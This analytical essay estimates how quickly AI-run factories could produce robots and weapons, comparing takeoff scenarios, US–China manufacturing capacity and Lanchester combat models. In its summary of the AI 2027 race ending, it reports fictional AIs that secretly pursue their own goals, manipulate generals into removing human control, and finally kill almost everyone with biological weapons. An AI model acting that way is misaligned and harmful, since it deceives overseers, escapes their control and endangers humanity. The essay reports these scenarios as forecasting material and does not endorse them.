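About four years is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the first doubling, but it relies on some generous assumptions. The first row has no building delays, and the third needs factories to run almost without a break. Binder's model also assumes that the whole country makes the best investments at every moment, which no government or market could achieve. However, companies may already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the wait.

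Converting what already exists would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but most of it is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which people are using and which are poorly suited to manufacturing. Binder finds that reusing this capital would speed up the growth of electricity by a few months at most. The case for retrofits still holds, since a car plant can become a drone plant, but there are too few car plants to change the total much.

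In Binder's fastest scenario, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. This is roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimate that industry could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a demand shock. In both cases, the robot workforce becomes large only several years after robots learn to do the work.

### Weapons now or factories first

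Arms factories and robot factories need the same scarce machine tools and construction workers in these early years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for them, so the prices of physical goods would at first rise, and more people might take factory jobs. A government that wants weapons soon has to decide how to split its machine tools between making weapons and making more machine tools.

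The invented economy puts numbers on that choice. Suppose the growing part can switch from machines to weapons at any time, and that a weapon takes as much work as a machine. The government can make weapons from the beginning, or it can expand first and switch later. This is the total number of weapons it has when war starts:

| War starts after | Weapons from the beginning | Best result from expanding first |
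|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 15 |
| 4 years | 40 | 45 |
| 8 years | 80 | 228 |

Expanding first loses a quarter of the weapons if the war is two years away, gains very little if it is four years away, and nearly triples the total if it is eight years away. These numbers depend on the 50 per cent growth rate, but at any rate similar to those Binder calculates, a country that expects to fight soon will get little from robot factories. The example also leaves out the time needed to train units and qualify new plants, so the early years would be worse than it shows.

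Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, which holds once the economy is doubling every year. But he also finds that energy output can't double within the first two years, even if the country reinvests everything it can. Machinery would grow much faster, and a government could give it to weapons plants, but then it couldn't be used for the growth that produces the fourfold lead.

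### What could slow it down

A table of 400 industries can't show a shortage of one product. TNT is a tiny part of the chemical industry, and the gears in a robot's knee are a tiny part of machinery, but a lack of either can stop a production line. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought advanced computer chips were the most likely example, because chip factories take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long waits by building more plants at once, but he said he hadn't looked into it in detail. A growing economy could probably solve each of these shortages, but finding and solving them takes time, and they would have to be solved one after another if fixing one exposed the next.

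Many economists doubt the assumption that machines could do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly, would limit the explosion in growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if the remaining task is simple. In a weapons plant, however, the remaining tasks might include handling explosives or certifying parts, which take training and experience. If 5 of every 100 workers do such a task and only a tenth of the other 95 could learn it, output could grow only about threefold.

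Growth theory mostly supports Binder if automation is complete. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, without automating research, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reaches a similar result from basic economic models but doesn't treat it as conclusive, because factors other than labour supply may also limit growth. Davidson had earlier listed the objections in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, including that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. American tank output did more than quadruple in a year during the Second World War, but tank factories could draw steel and workers from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do.

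Companies will also need time to adopt the robots. If a country has a one-year capability lead, a three-year delay could decide which side has the weapons first, unless its rival takes just as long to adopt the robots. Binder considers a few years of delay negligible because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but it is a poor answer for a country trying to use a short lead.

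Laws could also slow the growth of robot factories. Binder expects the work to move wherever governments allow it, and thinks profits and the fear of falling behind would make a ban very hard to sustain. This argument is persuasive for car factories but less so for ammunition plants, which a country can't easily move abroad. Safety rules for explosives would still apply if robots did the work, because an explosion would destroy the plant either way.

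Raw materials look like a weaker objection. Mining is about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so even large increases in its cost barely slow the economy. Ore gets worse as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, and Binder estimates that after the economy had doubled a few times, copper mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. But he concludes that the combined effect of metals on growth would be small, partly because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

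National supply is a harder problem than world supply. Dysprosium, a rare earth metal that keeps magnets strong at high temperatures, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. The common kind of magnet without rare earths stores only about a tenth as much energy. Binder's model of the transition assumes that existing trade continues. In a war between the United States and China it probably wouldn't, and American robot makers would have to build a supply of magnets while trying to double everything else.

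The largest uncertainty is whether robots will be able to do the work. Binder argues that control has always been the missing part. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people with simple two-fingered hooks for hands have welded and farmed, so a capable AI should be able to do a great deal with modest hardware. This is a good argument that robots could do most factory jobs, but it doesn't establish when they will be able to, and the calculations start only from that point. An online post sharing a podcast interview by Moorhouse (2026) similarly criticizes Binder's work for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but indicating very little about how likely it is.

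## What dates do AI takeoff scenarios give for robots and weapons?

Binder calculates from the day when robots can do all the work, but doesn't estimate when that day will come. AI scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the technology might develop, do give dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the argument about steamships, wrote the best-known one, *AI 2027*, with Lifland, Larsen and two other colleagues (2025). It follows a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

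In September 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against the company. The story splits in October, when a committee of company and government representatives decides how to respond. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI.

| Date | What happens in the race ending |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the work of the best human coder |
| November 2027 | DeepCent is three months behind |
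| December 2027 | OpenBrain has superintelligence |
| Mid-2028 | Both countries hand AI a large role in their armed forces and open special economic zones for new factories |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | Both countries have new weapons, then agree to stop the build-up |

The new weapons appear 13 to 24 months after superintelligence. They include poisonous drones the size of insects, bird-sized drones to hunt them, and new intercontinental missiles and interceptors. The factories start only in mid-2028, so designing and building the weapons takes between 6 and 18 months. DeepCent's AI is close behind and both countries build at about the same speed, so neither gets a useful period of superiority.

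The story moves quickly partly because the armed forces stop resisting. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the Defense Department to buy more from the leading AI company in late 2026, while the department's bureaucracy slowed integration. By mid-2028 the generals overcome their discomfort and take people out of the loop. The AI has told them that China is building terrifying new weapons, and it promises to match them within a few months. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing, and both AIs are secretly pursuing their own goals. The main narrative then goes from factories to finished weapons without flight tests or unit training. Insect-sized drones might need little of either, but fielding a new long-range missile without them would be a gamble.

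In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down use of the suspect AI while researchers investigate, and OpenBrain shuts it down later. The company gives up some speed, people stay in control, and the two governments reach a deal in mid-2028 instead of 2029.

### A million robots a month

The build-up is modeled on the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, but with superintelligent managers. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build better factories. The AI gives human workers detailed construction instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into expanding capacity further, and only part of the rest goes into weapons.

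Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and sooner while they could buy from the ordinary economy. They point out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, which looks right for an assembly plant. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.1 cars per square foot, a plant makes about one car per square metre each year, or about 1.7 tonnes of cars if each weighs 1.6 tonnes. A 30-centimetre concrete floor weighs about 0.7 tonnes per square metre, and the roof and machinery add to that.

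But the comparison leaves out the weight of the factories that supply an assembly plant with steel, engines and electronics. The plant also can't make the presses it depends on. Binder's tables count the suppliers and give a similar doubling time once an economy has the right mix of industries, so the estimate may hold for the later years even though the argument for it is weak.

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought ordinary industry could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, so *AI 2027* exceeds that range two years earlier. Its rate is also 60 times the 200,000 a year that they expect at the end of 2027. Even Davidson and Hadshar's optimistic estimate of the gain from AI-directed human labour was about tenfold over a few years, so a further factor of six would have to come from something else, within a year.

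The target looks no easier given recent output. Companies were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. To reach 12 million by the end of 2028, output would have to double about every four months. American synthetic rubber, the fastest of the wartime cases, took five months to double. If humanoid output doubled every nine months until the zones opened in mid-2028, it would then have to double about every five weeks, while converting a single American factory takes 6 to 10 months.

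The figure is more believable if few of the robots are humanoids. Kokotajlo and colleagues write of "a variety of robots", and industry already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Metal wouldn't be scarce, since 12 million robots of 60 kg each weigh about as much as 450,000 cars. Parts such as reducers would be scarce, but a superintelligent designer might find a way to use fewer. It would still have to finish the designs, convert the plants and find the suppliers in about six months.

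### Aschenbrenner's couple of years

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how fast military technology would advance but gives no dates for weapons. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that pace, an army replaying the twentieth century would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He concludes that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

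Aschenbrenner's scenario implies a lag of about two years for each generation of weapons, including manufacturing. Billions of automated scientists would do the research, and robot factories would supply "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Aschenbrenner admits that many frictions could slow this down, but he doesn't estimate them.

He argues that the leader wouldn't need anything godlike, citing the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Biddle would attribute much of that to Iraqi mistakes. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained with them before the war began, so the example is good evidence of what a fielded lead can do, but not of how long it takes to field a laboratory lead.

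Aschenbrenner's claim about quantity is weaker. He thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies of the same size both grow by 30 per cent a year and one starts two years earlier, it ends up with about 1.7 times the other's output (1.3²). That margin is useful, but the dominance he describes would need a longer lead or much faster growth.

His shortest timetable, in which a lead of months is decisive, depends on attacks that need few factories, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and biological weapons. The race ending of *AI 2027* also relies on biological weapons. In 2030 the AI uses them to kill almost everyone, and drones only hunt down the survivors.

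### Slower AI, with more robots waiting

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo, 2025) describes a slower takeoff than *AI 2027*, which Romeo co-wrote earlier. AI takes over all coding at the AI companies only in January 2033, mostly because training data is short. Long, complicated jobs are hard to learn because nobody has an easy automatic way to judge whether the work is good, and robots lack data about physical tasks until simulated worlds improve in 2028. After 2033 the story splits into branches. In the slower one, AI has to learn on the job, so the country that puts the most AI to work pulls ahead.

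In one takeoff scenario, China and the United States have each spent $400 billion on robots by early 2032. China has 200 million at $2,000 each, and the United States has 40 million at $10,000 each. China gets superintelligence in June 2035, four months ahead of the United States, and gives it control of nearly a billion robots. By the end of that year, the AI has built an air-defence system over the whole country that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders. The lag from superintelligence to fielded weapons is at most six months.

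The robot figures are more plausible than they look. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024. To make 100 million robots a year, as it does in the scenario, it would have to double output roughly every 11 months for eight years. If prices fall by a fifth with each doubling, as Todd assumes, the price of a $20,000 robot would drop to about $3,100, so $2,000 is only somewhat optimistic. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031 by extending the current trend, though they warn against trusting this extrapolation.

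The scenario's last six months are much harder to believe. The number of robots and drones doubles every month, while Binder's fastest estimate, with production methods redesigned for robots, was a doubling every four months. If monthly doubling were possible, a four-month lead would mean 16 times the production, which explains why a small lead is decisive in this scenario but not in *AI 2027*. The AI also has half a year to invent, test and build enough interceptors to protect all of China. Lockheed Martin took all of 2025 to deliver 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors.

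The story took three Sundays to write, and its author calls the ending the weakest part and says the robot forecast was "mostly based on vibes". But it includes an effect that the faster scenarios miss. If AI arrives later, more robots and robot factories will already exist, so the lag between AI and fielded weapons could be shorter even though the weapons come later.

### AI 2040 and its permits

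In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*. It recommends a course of action for governments, which the group calls Plan A, so its dates aren't a forecast. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The agreement confines AI-run industry to inspected special economic zones and limits growth in robot and computer chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots. Demand exceeds the cap by so much that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, according to passages quoted in an online commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*.

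Fourfold growth is close to what American tank factories achieved in the Second World War, and at least as fast as Denain and Rivière's plausible path for ordinary industry. A cap at that level would barely limit ordinary industry, so a high permit price makes sense only if AI-run factories could grow much faster.

The commentator thought $200,000 sounded too low for a robot permit, and the arithmetic in Davidson and Hadshar's note supports that. The hard-working robot in their example earns $240,000 a year, which would cover the permit's price in ten months. Companies would probably bid more, unless permits expired quickly or each robot earned less once there were 80 million of them.

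Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year even with the slowdown. In a footnote that one reader copied into the comments on the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70 per cent a year, or a doubling every 16 months, which is close to Binder's rate for an economy that already has the right mix of industries.

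Plan A aims to stop an arms race, so it gives no basis for estimating the lag from superintelligence to new weapons. One of its safeguards relies on existing armed forces. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side could send forces to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips to prevent their capture.

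*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a post sympathetic to the plan, quotes a warning that on the plan's default path, which has no such limits, AI could go from beating the top human experts to superintelligence in two months. No country could build a factory in that time, so a government that broke the deal would have superintelligence well before it had any new weapons.

### The lags side by side

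| Scenario | Superintelligence | New weapons in the field | Implied lag | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | 2029 | 13 to 24 months | converted factories, human workers under AI direction, generals who stop resisting |
| Situational Awareness | no date | a new generation every couple of years | about two years | research ten times faster, then robot factories |
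| Romeo, slower branch | June 2035 | late 2035 | six months at most | nearly a billion robots already built |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2040, or 2030 without a deal | no race | none | a treaty that caps robots and chips |

Even the longest of these lags is short compared with the time real programmes take. Large American programmes take an average of 11 years to reach initial operational capability, according to GAO, and the Air Force's fast drone programme will need more than six and a half years to get from prototype contracts to its first 150 aircraft. People ran those programmes, and AI might run them faster. But the shell plants and missile lines of the past four years were also waiting for presses, explosives and suppliers, and the scenarios don't explain how AI would get those sooner.

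Both scenarios that include a race also show what governments might do during the lag. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres and considers using the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres. In the slower scenario, the two countries sabotage each other's AI projects for about a year, and American drones and robots smuggled into China attack data centres there. These attacks use weapons that already exist, so a leader that needs a year or more to field something new has to protect its computers and factories throughout.

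### Revisions and doubts

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in their story. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their 2026 plan puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. If weapons still took 13 to 24 months to follow, they would arrive in 2031 or 2032.

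That revision removes much of the conflict with Denain and Rivière. The revised date for a million robots a month is around the end of 2031, and they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible about a year earlier. The closer match depends on demand taking off at the end of 2027, as they assume, but orders for humanoids show little sign of that yet.

Romeo has also changed some views, and now expects China's chipmaking to progress more slowly than in the story and robot training data to come from people wearing cameras or from warehouses of practising robots. These changes affect when the robots become useful more than how fast factories could build them.

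Economists are more doubtful about the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave an average chance of 14 per cent that AI in 2030 would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. They also didn't expect big departures from the usual economic trends. Forecasts like these have tended to underestimate progress in software, but robotics has advanced more slowly, so a forecaster could be wrong about software and still be right about robots.

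The summary of Plan A praises it highly but calls for more explanation of its robotics forecasts and for coverage of what happens if AI improves more slowly than expected. Much factory work is also harder than it looks. Folded sheet metal, for example, springs back by an amount that varies with the batch and the tool, and experienced workers correct for this by feel.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee debated whether robots will be limited more by their intelligence or by the supply of robot bodies. Lee could imagine AI becoming clever enough to run everything within ten years but still having too few robots to do it. Cotra thought intelligence was the bigger limit, as it had been for self-driving cars, and that companies making 10,000 humanoids a year and expanding might provide plenty of bodies by then.

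Lee's objection is strongest against Aschenbrenner's robot factories. It applies less to *AI 2027*, because human workers do most of the early building, and in the slower story a billion robots exist before they are needed. So for the first year or two after superintelligence, the number of robots may matter less than whether enough skilled people and machine tools are available to build weapons.

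## Can a rival with more factories cancel a lead in design?

China has more factory workers and machine tools than any other country, while the United States has the best AI models, by a few months on most estimates. If American AI designed a better weapon first, China might still field older weapons in greater numbers, or copy the design and make more of it.

### How much more China makes

China produced 28 per cent of the world's manufacturing value added in 2023, more than the United States, Japan and Germany combined, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*. Aris (2026), in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, puts the American share at about 17 per cent. The Council on Competitiveness' *Global Manufacturing Power Is Concentrating* (2025) shows a wider gap, with China at 35 per cent, nearly three times the American share. That estimate probably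 counts everything factories sell, including the parts Chinese factories buy from each other.

The two countries are much closer in advanced industries, which range from machinery to software. *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, shows China slightly ahead. But much of the American total comes from IT services. China has the larger share of every other advanced industry except pharmaceuticals and a transport category that includes aircraft.

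| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing value added | 28% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Share of world manufacturing, Council on Competitiveness | 35% | about 12% | 2.9 |
| Share of world output in advanced industries | 24.9% | 22.3% | 1.1 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | about 380,000 | 38,000 | 10 |

The American robot figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The Chinese figure is an estimate, because the federation has said only that China installed about ten times as many robots as the United States. Chinese companies supplied 57 per cent of China's robot market in 2024, up from 47 per cent a year earlier, according to China Daily, so a foreign embargo on robots would hurt China less each year.

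It is less clear that the overall gap is still growing. Baldwin's *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* found that China's share of world output levelled off after 2015 and slipped between 2020 and 2022. But ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) reports a UN projection that the American share will keep falling until 2030.

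China's lead is largest in shipbuilding. Its yards build more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and American yards build well under 1 per cent. A US naval intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. That figure is a poor guide to how many warships China can field, since a destroyer also needs radars, missiles and a trained crew. But the Pentagon counted more than 370 Chinese ships and submarines in 2024, against just under 300 in the US Navy, whose ships are larger on average. A country with many yards can also repair damaged ships sooner.

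### Drone parts and minerals

Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and most of the motors, batteries and cameras in them. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American maker of small drones, in October 2024, the company lost its only battery supplier and for months could give customers just one battery per drone.

China also refines roughly nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which are used to move missile fins and aircraft controls. Since 2023 it has tightened export controls on these and other metals.

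| Date | Chinese measure | Military use of the metals |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters need licences for gallium and germanium | Radar chips, infrared lenses |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | Ammunition |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending all three to the United States | |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | Armour-piercing rounds |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | Heat-resistant magnets |
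| October 2025 | Wider rules that reach foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | |
| November 2025 | China suspends the October rules and the December 2024 ban for about a year | |

The November truce left in place the April licence requirements and an older rule against supplying American military users. The April controls disrupted civilian factories within weeks, when Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for about a week because it had run out of magnets.

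Stockpiles run out sooner than current use suggests, because a country draws on them fastest when it is expanding production. A stock that would last 12 months at today's rate lasts less than four if missile output rises 3.2-fold, as Lockheed Martin plans for its PAC-3 MSE interceptor. The American magnet plant that the Pentagon is backing won't open until 2028. AI might find a design that needs less dysprosium, but engineers would then have to qualify the new magnet, and they might not finish in time for a war.

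### Why numbers count twice

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much a larger force gains from its size. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result for two forces, red and green, in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy. R and G are their numbers, and r and g are the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys per day:

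red losses per day = g × G

green losses per day = r × R

Multiplying each side's effectiveness by the square of its numbers gives rR² and gG². R falls at the rate gG, so rR² falls at the rate 2rgRG. G falls at the rate rR, so gG² also falls at the rate 2rgRG. Because both quantities shrink equally fast, the side that starts with the larger one still has forces left when the other has none. This is *Lanchester's square law*. It means that a side with three times the numbers can match an opponent whose units are each nine times as effective.

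A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Before machine guns and modern artillery, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful, according to the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*.

Burdette et al. (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, use the square law to ask whether AI favours quantity or quality. Their historical example is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51. By the square law, three P-51s for every jet would have been enough to offset that advantage.

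ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a modern version, in which 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, lose to 950 cheap drones. The drones' strength is 950² = 902,500 and the jets' is 9 × 300² = 810,000, so about 304 drones survive (√92,500). The margin is narrow, because with 900 drones the two forces would wipe each other out.

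Larger forces used to cost more in total as well. Burdette et al. think AI changes that, because a robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or years of pilot training, and the air force can store it like a missile. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental XQ-58. Three such drones would therefore cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20 (3 ÷ 4.7).

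In this comparison, though, the cheap drones are American and the expensive jets are Chinese. A country with fewer factories can have the larger force if it picks a simpler weapon, and Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that cheap expendable drones could help the United States against a rival with larger forces. But the rival can also build cheap drones, and then the advantage returns to the country with the larger drone industry, which is China.

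If weapons output matched the shares of manufacturing in the table, China would make 1.6 to 2.9 times as many weapons as the United States, and American weapons would have to be 2.7 to 8.5 times as effective to compensate. Burdette et al. treat the Me 262's ninefold advantage as roughly the most that any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. That limit comes from a time when rivals were a few years apart at a normal rate of progress. But Kokotajlo's argument about thirty years of progress in a few months implies that an AI leader could exceed it. If the leader's weapons were 30 times as effective, the rival would need about 5.5 times as many weapons.

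### When the square law fails

The law assumes that every unit can aim at every enemy unit. If green hides its units and red has to fire into the area where they might be, each red shot is less likely to hit as green's numbers fall. Strength then depends on numbers, not their square, so three times the numbers offsets only three times the quality. The value of extra factories therefore depends partly on how well each side can hide and find units. ScienceBlog describes the RAND report's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's sensors. Hiding this way reduces a larger force's advantage over a smaller one.

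The larger force also has to arrive together. Suppose the 950 drones arrive in two groups of 475. The 300 jets, which lost to all 950 at once, would beat the first group with 255 jets left and the second with about 200 left. In a war over Taiwan, the number of weapons each side could use at once would depend on ships, airfields and fuel, and the United States would have to bring most of its weapons across the Pacific.

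When red greatly outnumbers green, each green unit always has a target in range, while most red units are still waiting for a chance to fire. MacKay shows that a much better green force can then win at least the early part of a battle that it would lose under the square law.

The law is a poor fit for two big battles of the Second World War, Kursk and the Ardennes, so researchers have let the exponent vary and estimated it from data. One analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of 0.7 instead of the law's 2.

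| Kind of fighting | Quality that three times the numbers offsets |
|---|---|
| Aimed fire with everyone in range | 9 times |
| Fire into an area where the enemy is hiding | 3 times |
| Average fit to past battles | about 2.2 times |

The estimates vary enormously from battle to battle, and MacKay concludes that this kind of model is of little use for predicting individual ones. Many battles are a series of small fights in which the larger army never uses all its units at once, so the low average doesn't show that numbers matter little in open combat.

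Missile attacks can make numbers matter more than Lanchester's laws predict. A ship or base can shoot down only so many missiles at a time, and any beyond that limit get through. If a base can stop 40, a salvo of 50 scores 10 hits and a salvo of 60 scores 20, so 20% more missiles do twice the damage. The Army War College article applies both this *salvo model* and Lanchester's laws to cheap drones. A better interceptor designed by AI would raise the limit, but the defender would still need enough interceptors to meet every salvo.

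Lanchester's basic equations also leave out reinforcements, weather, misjudgement and luck, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes. Factories affect a long war through reinforcements. The square law still holds when steady deliveries are added to the equations. If both sides start with nothing and send each new weapon straight to the front, a side that makes weapons three times as fast can still offset an enemy whose weapons are nine times as good.

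### A race between a head start and a larger base

Suppose the leader makes 1 unit a year and its AI lets it double that rate every year. The rival makes 3 units a year for two years, then learns to grow just as quickly. The totals count everything each side has made since the start.

| Year | Leader's yearly rate | Rival's yearly rate | Leader's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
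| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

The leader's production rate passes the rival's after 19 months. From year 2 onwards it stays at 4/3 of the rival's, because both rates are then doubling at the same pace. The leader has the larger total only after about 37 months, or later if the rival also started with the larger stockpile. At the end of the first year the rival has made twice as many weapons, so under the square law the leader's weapons would have to be more than four times as good to compensate.

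The head start needed depends on how fast production can double:

leader's final rate ÷ rival's = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time) ÷ rival's starting advantage

| Head start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 24 months | 21 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| 36 months | 171 | 2.7 | 0.94 |

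A figure below 1 means the leader never catches up. To overcome a threefold disadvantage, the leader needs a head start of about 1.6 doubling times, which is 19 months if production doubles yearly. Current AI leads are much shorter. Binder's central estimate for the first doubling of a whole economy was about four years, and at that rate a leader with a two-year head start would still make less than half as much as the rival. The first doubling of a drone or missile line could be much faster, but existing factories would still matter most during a short lead.

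The head start here is the gap between the dates when the two industries start growing quickly, which can be shorter than the capability lead. A rival that converts its factories sooner gains time, as it does in the window of superiority. The two industries can also double at different speeds. If the rival catches up in AI after two years and its industry then doubles every 10 months while the leader's still takes 12, perhaps because Chinese builders finish factories sooner, the rival regains the industrial lead about 25 months after catching up in AI.

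### Could the leader outgrow everybody?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a leader that never fights but grows until it produces nearly all of the world's output. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

Economies now double roughly every 30 years, and two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that this would change once robots could build more robots, because growth would speed up as an economy got larger. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at 3 and another at 1, then by the time the larger has tripled to 9, the smaller has reached only about 1.3, and the ratio between them has grown from 3-to-1 to 7-to-1.

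Without an AI lead, this argument favours whoever starts bigger. Davidson then raises objections to it himself.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a group. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A leader that wants to outgrow the rest first needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead might provide this, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25 per cent, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

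**Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce everyone's output to a third, but a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. A gradual break would reduce output less. This answer assumes that one kind of output can replace another, which is a riskier assumption in a war, because a country with 70 per cent of world output and no dysprosium still can't make the magnets it needs.

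Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it and take it apart. When OpenAI published results for its o1 model, the announcement alone helped others to reproduce it. He also expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, American AI would instruct workers in German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales for years. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

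Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion of the essay. He argued that spying, leaking and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so they won't become 100 times faster when the leader's research does. A foreign company would still need months to take apart a new robot and retool its plant, and the robot would be obsolete before the copy was ready. Secrets would also become harder to steal once AI systems did the research and no human employees knew the important details.

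Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only when both sides have similar AI. He thought a side six months behind during a very fast takeoff might do research about 100 times slower. Davidson agreed that reverse engineering could then be too slow, but said the gap might close while the factories still had years of growth ahead.

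The argument therefore depends on how fast factories could multiply. To go from 17 per cent of world manufacturing to half, a country has to increase its output almost fivefold relative to everyone else's. That is 2.3 doublings, or one every 2.6 months during a six-month lead. Binder's fastest estimate was one every four months. Kokotajlo is probably right that a far weaker AI would copy too slowly, but his conclusion holds only if factories also multiply faster than the best available estimates allow.

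He added that the leader could outgrow the rest provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo, and even an embargo might fail if the leader needed few imports to get started. An American lead would be vulnerable to an embargo, since China already controls many of the materials that new robot factories would need.

### What the factory count leaves out

The leader can also use its allies' factories. On Aris's figures, the United States, the eurozone and Japan together have about 37 per cent of world manufacturing value added, against China's 28 per cent. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships that China doesn't. American law bars the Navy from building its ships in foreign yards unless the president makes an exception, so the United States could gain a lot of shipbuilding capacity by changing that law.

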